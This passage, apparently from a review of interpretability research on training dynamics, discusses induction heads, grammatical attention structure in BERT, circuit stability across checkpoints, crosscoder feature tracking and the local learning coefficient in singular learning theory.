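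*Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews a later account by Varma and co-workers that builds on the same idea. A network needs larger weights to memorise more examples, but the weights it needs for a general rule stay about the same size. Below some critical dataset size, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the rule. Varma and co-workers predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its accuracy on new data if training continued on a small enough dataset, and that networks trained near the critical size would reach only partial accuracy. Experiments confirmed both predictions, which supports the account more strongly than fitting it to finished runs would have.

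The restricted and excluded losses could not have forecast the jump in the original run, because both are computed using the five frequencies, which came from the final weights. Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that can be computed without knowing those frequencies. The sum of squared weights falls throughout the plateau, but it does not show what is forming. The concentration of the weights in a few frequencies is more informative, but it rises sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss is already dropping.

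### The two-head circuit for repeated text

Induction heads, a type of circuit in language models, are simple enough to study in the same way. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied them in 34 transformers over the course of training. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using the text it has already seen, with no change to its weights.

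The circuit combines two attention heads in different layers. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. Suppose the text is A B C A B, and the current position is the second A.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first B now also carries the information that an A came before it.
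2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A forms a query that matches positions just after an A. The key at the first B fits.
3. The induction head copies the token from that position and raises the logit for B.

Once the model has read the second B, the same steps lead it to predict C. The rule works for any tokens, including combinations that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by running each model on a repeated random sequence of tokens, where memorised word statistics don't help.

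"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed almost constant. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the average loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

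Predictions for single words changed in the way the circuit implies, including where they got worse. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs".

Still, the two changes might share a cause. A model might learn at that point to combine information across layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other useful mechanisms. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit would be easier to form. They replaced each key k_j with a blend of itself and the key before it:

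s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The key at the first B now contains some of A's key, so a single head can find the match without an earlier layer. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual.

The smeared-key experiment is good evidence that the link between neighbouring tokens was what small models lacked. It is weaker evidence about induction heads, because smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that uses pairs of adjacent tokens. Olsson and colleagues rated the experiment as weak evidence for large models.

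### Removing a head or changing how it forms

A more common test is to remove a head from the trained network. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models.

Removing a component from a trained network can make it seem more important than it is. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a leftover from early training may become so entangled with other components that the network performs badly without it, even though a network that had never developed it might do just as well. Removal can also hide a component's importance if other components do the same job. Changing the component's formation during training lets the rest of the network develop in response, so it can show whether the behaviour needs the component in order to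 develop, which no test on the finished network can show.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found that extra induction heads can speed up learning even when the trained network doesn't need them. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a character to classify. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to find the matching character and copy its label. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Accuracy was about 98% when the researchers removed the strongest head, and also when they kept only that head. Removing heads one at a time would therefore have made most of them appear to do nothing. Networks trained from the start with a single second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly.

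They then asked why induction heads appear so abruptly. To find out, they used clamping, which fixes selected activations throughout training at the values a finished circuit would produce, so the network only has to learn the rest. They divided the circuit into three parts: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output.

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
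|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

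Each part improves gradually, or nearly so, when learned alone. The plateau appears when a network has to learn several parts together, because improving one part barely lowers the loss while the others are poor. Saxe and colleagues' deep linear network has S-shaped learning curves for the same reason. Each layer's gradient includes the other layer's weights as a factor, so it is small while those weights are small.

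The division into parts also explains how the data affect timing. Using more kinds of character or more labels delayed the drop. When Singh and colleagues isolated the parts, more kinds of character slowed only the matching, and more labels slowed only the copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. Because the isolated parts learn much faster than the whole circuit, training them briefly might be enough to predict the effect of a change in the data.

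In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simplified transformer and a minimal task, the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. Within those three dimensions, the time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length. This work comes closer than most circuit studies to the closed equations that theorists have for linear networks, although it covers only a modified architecture.

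### In-context learning can fade

In-context learning does not always last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a similar character task, but kept the label for each kind of character fixed throughout training. A network could solve it by copying the label from the context or by memorising each character's label. To find out which method the network used, they tested it on sequences with new random labels, where only copying works.

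Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Earlier experiments with the same set-up had stopped at 500,000, before the peak, and so missed the decline. Making the model deeper did not prevent the decline, but training on more kinds of character slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. These networks moved from a general method to memorising, which is the reverse of what happens in grokking. The evidence comes from small models and artificial data, with two seeds per setting, and does not establish that language models trained on ordinary text lose the ability.

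Large language models also seem to depend on induction heads less than the early work suggested. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as translating a word. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

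Heads that score highly as induction heads tend to score fairly highly as function-vector heads, and vice versa, so the effect of simply removing one kind is hard to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did little harm to the ability to learn a task from ten examples, about the same as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads did considerable harm. In the 70-million-weight model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

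The conflict with Olsson and colleagues' findings arises mainly because the studies measured in-context learning differently. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. Learning a task from examples and using a long text to predict its next word are both called in-context learning, but they rely on different heads.

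Across training checkpoints, many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. The order alone does not establish this. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

### Suppressing attention to grammar

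Chen and colleagues ran that kind of test on a different structure in BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on words grammatically related to the current one. For "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure and measure it by the share of words for which attention picks out the correct grammatical parent.

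The structure appeared abruptly, at about the same time in each of three seeds, as the loss fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards the models improved sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. This order fits the idea that grammatical ability depends on the structure, but the structure could also be a by-product of something else. Across seeds, the structure's strength did not correlate with the models' abilities.

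To find out, they added a term to the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically connected words)

A positive λ suppresses the structure, and a negative one promotes it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of general language tasks.

| Treatment of the structure | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
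| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed, the sharp improvement in grammar never clearly occurred, and the final score was 0.67 instead of 0.74. This is evidence that the structure helps cause the improvement. But guessing would score 0.50, so the suppressed models must have learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. Their loss and GLUE scores were also worse, so part of the decline in grammar may just reflect a weaker model. Forcing the network to ignore grammatically connected words also deprives it of useful clues to meaning.

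Promoting the structure did not improve the model's grammar and made the model worse in other respects. When the structure was suppressed, the loss dropped steeply at about 6,000 steps, long before the structure normally appears. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure competes with another useful strategy.

Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps produced a slightly lower loss than leaving it alone. That duration was chosen because it gave the lowest loss of those tried, which makes the advantage look larger, and the advantage faded with longer training. The timing of suppression had a larger effect. Ending it during the early drop, at around 6,000 steps, did lasting damage, and the resulting models were the worst on every measure. When suppression ended later than that, the structure never made its usual jump.

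### What stays the same across checkpoints, sizes and seeds

A circuit found at the end of training may have worked differently earlier. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports that mechanisms in Pythia models stayed stable while the components that carried them out changed. One example is a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the finished 160-million-parameter model, induction heads help to detect the repeated name. Another group of heads passes this information to name-mover heads, which attend to the name that occurred once and copy it. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

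Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step in this chain depended on the heads expected to supply it. They disabled those heads and divided the damage by the damage from disabling every head that could supply the step. Once the circuit had formed, the resulting shares stayed fairly constant for the rest of training. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads at the end of the chain. The shares were also high in models with up to 2.8 billion weights, with small differences. For example, the larger models also used heads that detect duplicate tokens directly, unlike the 160-million-weight model.

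The individual heads were much less stable. One head in layer 4 of the smallest of these models became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, yet performance held up. In another task, choosing a later year, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Tigges and colleagues suggest that networks can repair themselves by shifting work to other heads, but they did not test how. A progress measure tied to one head would have wrongly indicated that the model had lost an ability that had moved to another head.

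The main components also appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Larger models did not always learn sooner. On the name task, models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights improved about as slowly as the one with 160 million. All of these models trained on the same text, which may help explain the similar timing. The tasks were also easy enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

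Results that hold across model sizes may not hold across random seeds. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that, near the point where an ability emerges, random variation can split otherwise identical runs into clusters that generalise differently. Other studies link such clusters to separate regions of low loss and to different internal mechanisms. Even when runs learn the same function, its location can vary. For example, the attention heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word appear in different layers in different runs. Researchers therefore need to check whether a mechanism found in one run also appears in others before attributing it to the training recipe.

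### Circuits after a change of objective

A change of objective late in training can preserve one circuit and reorganise another. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two models with 7 billion weights each, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, which other researchers had converted from Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 respectively. The conversion replaced ordinary left-to-right prediction with filling in masked tokens over several steps, using context on both sides.

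For each task, Kong and colleagues ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on the output and kept the top 1,000 in each model. They then measured the overlap between the original and converted models by dividing the number of connections in both sets by the number in at least one. They also calculated the average layer of the important components, weighted by effect. The name task and the later-year task depend mostly on earlier text. Countdown requires writing an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and infilling requires supplying a missing phrase in the middle of a passage, so both depend on the whole sequence.

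| Task | Models | Overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen2.5 to Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5 to Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 to Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
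| Infilling | Qwen2.5 to Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 corresponds to about 320 shared connections out of 1,000, and 0.008 to about 16. On the name task, disabling the shared connections cut accuracy to 28%, whereas disabling an equal number of unshared ones left it at about 92%. On Countdown, the important components moved from the middle of the network to the early layers. Disabling these early components lowered accuracy much more than disabling random or late ones.

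Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves old circuits where they still suit the task. The shift in depth supports this better than the overlap does. In both models, the circuits shifted to much earlier layers on the two tasks that need the whole sequence, but Dream's overlap was higher on infilling than on names. The comparison covers only examples that both versions of a model solved, about a fifth of the Countdown examples. It cannot show whether the reorganisation was gradual, because it has no checkpoints between the two versions. It also cannot show which change caused the reorganisation, because the conversion changed the training data and the method of prediction along with the objective.

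### Measures built for one known mechanism

In most of these studies, researchers had to know what the network would learn before they could measure its progress. Nanda and colleagues analysed their network largely by hand, and their measures apply to small networks trained on one kind of arithmetic. They had no theory of how much a measure must change before behaviour changes, so even someone who knew the five frequencies in advance could not have calculated when test accuracy would jump. Chen and colleagues relied on linguists' existing theory of grammar and on a program that could label Wikipedia with it. Tigges and colleagues automated the search for important connections, but their tests for each type of head came from earlier studies of finished models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a general pattern in which researchers derive progress measures from the finished mechanism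 and apply them retroactively.

Automation would reduce the labour, but a measure built from the final circuit can still miss mechanisms that formed and disappeared during training. In the experiments where in-context learning faded, someone who examined only the final network would have found that it had memorised its labels, and would have had no reason to look for the earlier copying mechanism.

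## Tracking individual features across checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder can find candidate features before anyone has worked out a mechanism. It is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of learned directions, with a penalty that keeps most directions inactive for any one token. These directions are called a dictionary, and researchers interpret each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

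If we fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, which is the obvious way to follow features through training, entry 500 in one dictionary has no connection with entry 500 in the next. Two dictionaries can also divide the same activations differently. For example, one might have a single feature for plural nouns while the other has separate features for plural nouns that name people and those that name objects.

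Matching features between separately trained sparse autoencoders is unreliable even when the model has not changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted autoencoders with 131,000 features to one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. Only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. If a feature is missing from the next checkpoint's autoencoder, the model may have lost it, or the new autoencoder may have divided the activations differently.

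### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting a single dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to compare the layers of a model, and also to compare two models. To study training, researchers run the same text through every checkpoint. For each token x, the crosscoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths f_i(x), called the code. Each checkpoint c has its own decoder, which holds a direction d_i,c for every feature, and rebuilds its activations as

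â_c(x) = b_c + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i,c

where b_c is a constant vector. Fitting the crosscoder minimises

Σ_c ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i,c‖

averaged over tokens, where a_c(x) is the actual activation. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the length, or norm, of its decoder direction. Without the norm in that product, the crosscoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

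The penalty also makes the decoder norm a measure of whether a feature is present. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on some token, and at one checkpoint the activation contains a component of length s along the feature's direction. The best decoder norm m minimises (s − m)² + λm, so m = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a component of length 2 gets a norm of 1.8, while a component of length 0.1 gets a norm of 0. A weak feature can therefore look absent and seem to emerge later than it did. Some later crosscoders use a penalty that levels off, which leaves strong features at nearly full length.

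The table shows an invented feature for plural subjects, with decoder directions in only two dimensions.

| Training step | Decoder direction | Norm, as a share of its maximum | Cosine similarity with the final direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | (0, 0.02) | 1% | 0 |
| 1,000 | (0.3, 0.4) | 25% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | (1.6, 1.2) | 100% | 0.8 |
| 143,000 | (2, 0) | 100% | 1 |

The feature emerges between steps 512 and 10,000, as its norm grows from almost nothing to its maximum. Its direction at step 512 means little because the vector is so short. After step 10,000, the feature rotates by about 37 degrees while its norm stays the same. If the norm later fell back to nearly zero, the feature would have disappeared. Only the shape of the norm's curve is meaningful, because doubling a feature's strengths and halving its decoder norms would leave the fit unchanged.

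Lindsey and colleagues point out that a crosscoder treats a feature as the same one if it is active on the same data, even if its direction changes. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead track features by fitting a dictionary to a model before fine-tuning and then fine-tuning the dictionary as well. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow how features change in models trained on one task after another.

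### When features appear in Pythia

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. It used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000.

Some features already existed in the randomly initialised network. These initialisation features mostly respond to particular tokens. Their norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly decayed. The other features began to form at about step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training. Some of these emergent features formed abruptly and others gradually, and few disappeared afterwards. Most stayed above a threshold norm for more than 60% of the checkpoints, close to the maximum of 66% (21 of 32) for a feature that appears at step 1,000 and persists.

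Around step 1,000, the emergent features turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions, then rotated slowly for the rest of training. Most of these features had very small norms before the turn, so their earlier directions may have been as meaningless as the one at step 512 in the table, which would make the turn less important.

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when hardly any new features have formed. Ge and colleagues found that in this period the model's predictions come to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, as Michaelov and colleagues had also observed. They propose that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase.

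Ge and colleagues also measured how crowded the features were. A feature counts as one full dimension if it is at right angles to all the others, and as half a dimension if one other feature of the same length points the same way. The total fell before the turning point and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They suggest that training compresses the initialisation features to make room for new ones.

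Simple rules identified three kinds of feature in the larger model. Previous-token features, which respond to the token before the current one, arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which are active where a repeated sequence is about to continue, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features tied to a topic or context. Pythia's first induction heads form at about step 1,000, so new induction features kept appearing long after the model could copy repeated text.

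More complicated features tended to peak later. A language model rated 100 emergent features for complexity from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak. That accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, so complexity is a poor guide to when any single feature will peak.

Ge and colleagues found the same division into initialisation and emergent features in two Pythia models trained from other seeds, in a GPT-2 model, and when they used different text or half as many checkpoints. In GPT-2 the initialisation features peaked later, because large position signals dominated the early activations.

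### Features that help with grammar

A feature can be present without affecting what the model does. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore measured how much each feature helps with a task at each checkpoint. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. For each prompt, they computed the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A feature's indirect effect (IE) is how much this difference rises when the feature's strength is set to zero. They estimated IE from gradients to save computation.

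The relative indirect effect compares the checkpoints:

RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / (sum of |IE| over all the checkpoints)

A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.4 and −0.5 scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The negative effect means that the feature made the model worse at that checkpoint, which the score alone does not show. The score also does not reflect the overall size of the effects, so Bayazit and colleagues first selected the features with the largest effects.

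They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to sets of two or three checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the activations changed sharply. In Pythia, accuracy on agreement rose from near chance (50%) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The table shows scores for four Pythia features.

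| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular fragments gave way to detectors for grammatical classes. The change continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had stopped improving, so the benchmark score would not have shown this later change. OLMo showed the same trend over a longer period.

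BLOOM was trained on text in many languages. After 6 billion tokens of training, the model had a detector for main verbs that worked only in English, and the features it shared across languages mostly detected punctuation. By 341 billion tokens, the features that mattered most for grammatical agreement overlapped much more across languages, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others, and most of the features Hindi did share detected punctuation. The researchers labelled the features by hand, so these descriptions depend on their judgement.

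Ge and colleagues ranked the features of the 160-million-weight Pythia model by estimated effect on three tasks, using 1,000 examples of each. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first, and features for the phrase between subject and verb came later. Three of the later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted subject-verb agreement, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. Random features had far less effect.

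When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. The top features apparently distinguish the two names but don't do everything else the task requires. Like the removal tests on circuits, these tests show what the model depends on at a checkpoint, but they don't show what was needed for the ability to develop.

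### Features of the output weights

A language model's final step computes each vocabulary token's logit as h · w, where h is the model's last activation vector and w is the token's row of weights in the unembedding matrix, or readout. Both h and these rows change during training, so a model can start to give the right answer because h has improved, because the rows have improved, or both.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the crosscoder directly to the rows. Each token has one code shared by 32 checkpoints, from which the decoders rebuild its row at each checkpoint. This method needs only the saved weights and doesn't require running text through the model, so it also covers rare tokens that a sample of text might not contain.

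In Pythia models of three sizes, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, around when emergent features begin to form in the middle layers. By step 1,000 in the smallest model, a simple classifier could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as animal nouns, from the readout's rows alone. OLMo-2-7B had a similar peak in change at 1 to 3% of its training, but it was not clearly larger than chance would produce.

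At step 512, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) could tell almost perfectly from the 6.9-billion-weight model's last activations whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's own choice of verb was still at chance, and replacing its readout with one from any other intermediate checkpoint left it at chance. When a model's outputs show an ability appearing early in training, that date may therefore mark when the readout caught up with the activations. Probes can lead to the opposite error because they can find information that the model is not yet using.

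Swapping readouts gave a less certain result for Pythia-1B at step 1,000. Using the final readout instead of the current one raised accuracy on agreement from 80% to 92.5%, but rotating the final readout to align as closely as possible with the current one lowered accuracy to 56.6%. The gain therefore depended on how the two sets of weights were oriented.

Eight features accounted for most of the final readout's advantage for the correct verb on these early activations. The final readout was 90% accurate when rebuilt from the dictionary. Removing the eight features lowered accuracy to 48.7%, while removing eight comparable random features resulted in 93.1%.

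Unlike the other crosscoder studies, this one also changed training. The team trained models with 31 million weights, varying only the learning rate of the readout. The typical feature's norm peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the normal rate. A higher rate also brought the model's outputs into line with its activations sooner. It greatly lowered the loss early on, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. Each setting had only one run. The readout's effect could also be smaller in large models, because it held about 42% of these models' weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

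### How reliable the feature histories are

Autoencoders find plausible features even in untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to trained Pythia models and to versions with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge where the feature was active. The descriptions often predicted a feature's activity about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. They failed only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This may be because text is itself sparse, since most words are rare, and random weights preserve that structure.

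However, the features differed in complexity, which the description scores did not reflect. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens, while in the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. A crosscoder that includes step 0 partly addresses this problem, because features of the random network, such as the initialisation features in Pythia, already have large norms at that step. Even a convincing description of an emergent feature does not show that the model uses it, which is why the removal tests matter.

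The dependence on the random seed is harder to avoid, because a crosscoder is also a fitted dictionary. It keeps one set of labels across checkpoints, but another fit might produce a different set. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature of an autoencoder was to reappear in an independent fit. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. In artificial data where the true features were known, different fits found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features, just as many pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

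Claims about many features together should therefore be more reliable than the history of any single feature, just as mechanisms recur across training runs more reliably than particular heads do. When He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to the Pythia readouts, the period of greatest change was the same in 20 of them. But the proportions of features that faded, persisted or emerged late varied with the dictionary's size and sparsity.

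Those proportions also depend on which checkpoints go into the fit. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout features peaked early and decayed. Excluding the checkpoints before step 256 reduced this share to 0.02%.

A crosscoder can split one concept into several features that appear one after another during training. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages. Each appeared suddenly, lasted for a while and vanished, and their periods did not overlap. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one feature for this concept, but larger dictionaries split it into more successive features. Such cases were rare and mostly involved features that are active very often. Still, before concluding that a model has forgotten a concept because its feature disappeared, researchers should check whether another feature with a similar direction takes over.

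Checkpoints that are far apart are harder to fit with one crosscoder. Bayazit and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured the increase in loss. The increase was usually below 0.2 but reached about 0.35 for widely separated checkpoints, which also left more dictionary entries that were never active. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared two models and found that features exclusive to one tended to be active more often and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. If the same is true of checkpoints, the features that have just emerged or disappeared may be the hardest to interpret. Adding intermediate checkpoints narrows the gaps, but memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

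Knowing reliably when a feature formed would still not explain why it formed. Biderman and colleagues criticize mechanistic interpretability in general for mostly describing what a model computes and not why training produced that computation. For instance, previous-token features appear before induction features, as one would expect if induction features were built from them, but as with attention heads, the order alone does not establish this. None of these studies blocked a single feature during training to see what still forms. The readout experiment changed the timing of a whole weight matrix.

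## Measuring learned structure by the geometry of the loss

Researchers need a known mechanism or a fitted dictionary to follow a circuit or a feature through training. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, suggests a measure that requires neither, based on how freely the weights can vary around a checkpoint before the predictions get worse. As a network learns more structure, the data should constrain more of its weights.

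### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose a network's weights w* are at a minimum of the loss. The nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum fill some volume V(ε). As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) as a local version of the central quantity in Watanabe's theory.

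With two weights, u and v, the volume is an area. The table gives the area of the low-loss region for three losses, counting only points within distance 1 of the minimum.

| Loss | Shape of the region | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Disc | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 1 |
| u⁴ + v² | Oval | 0.111 | 0.0035 | 3/4 |
| (u + v)² | Strip | 0.283 | 0.0283 | 1/2 |

Making ε 100 times smaller divides the area by 100^λ, which is 100 for the disc, about 32 for the oval and 10 for the strip. The disc has radius √ε, so its area is proportional to ε. In the oval, the range of v is proportional to √ε and the range of u to ε^(1/4), so v contributes 1/2 to λ and u contributes 1/4. In the strip, u and v can change a great deal as long as their sum stays near zero, so only the width shrinks, in proportion to √ε.

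The two-weight network from earlier sections, with output ab and a target of 6, behaves like the strip. Every pair with ab = 6 fits the data, and the low-loss region is a band along that curve, so λ is 1/2. In a network with d weights, λ is d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and each direction in which the loss does not change at all lowers λ by 1/2. Twice λ is therefore a kind of effective number of weights. The exact volume law also has a factor of log(1/ε) raised to some power, but that power is zero in these examples.

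Sharpness and λ measure different things. The loss 1000u² + v² is far sharper than u² + v², but as the loss threshold falls, the area below it shrinks at the same rate for both, so both have λ = 1. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore warn against thinking of λ as the breadth of a valley. Counting the nonzero curvatures does not give λ either, because u⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum and would count as a free direction, even though the loss rises along it.

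The definition also depends on how large a neighbourhood counts as "near". *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can lower λ but never raise it, because a region's λ is the smallest λ of any point in it.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

Bayesian learning does not pick one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability, called its posterior probability, which after n examples is proportional to e^(−nL), where L is the loss, multiplied by whatever probability the setting had at the start. A whole neighbourhood's share depends on its lowest loss and on how many settings come close to it. Settings with a loss more than about 1/n above the minimum contribute little, so the share is roughly e^(−nL) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy of the neighbourhood:

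F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the neighbourhood's minimum. The posterior concentrates where F is lowest. Watanabe's full formula includes smaller terms.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 20. At n = 1,000, their free energies are about 569 and 628, so the simpler solution A is more probable. At n = 100,000, they are about 50,115 and 49,230, so the more accurate solution B is more probable. The free energies are equal near n = 9,100. Ignoring the smaller terms, A has about 99% of the probability at n = 8,600, and B has about 99% at n = 9,600. In singular learning theory, this switch is called a phase transition. The formula predicts that such switches lower the loss and raise λ, because the accuracy term grows faster with n than the complexity term.

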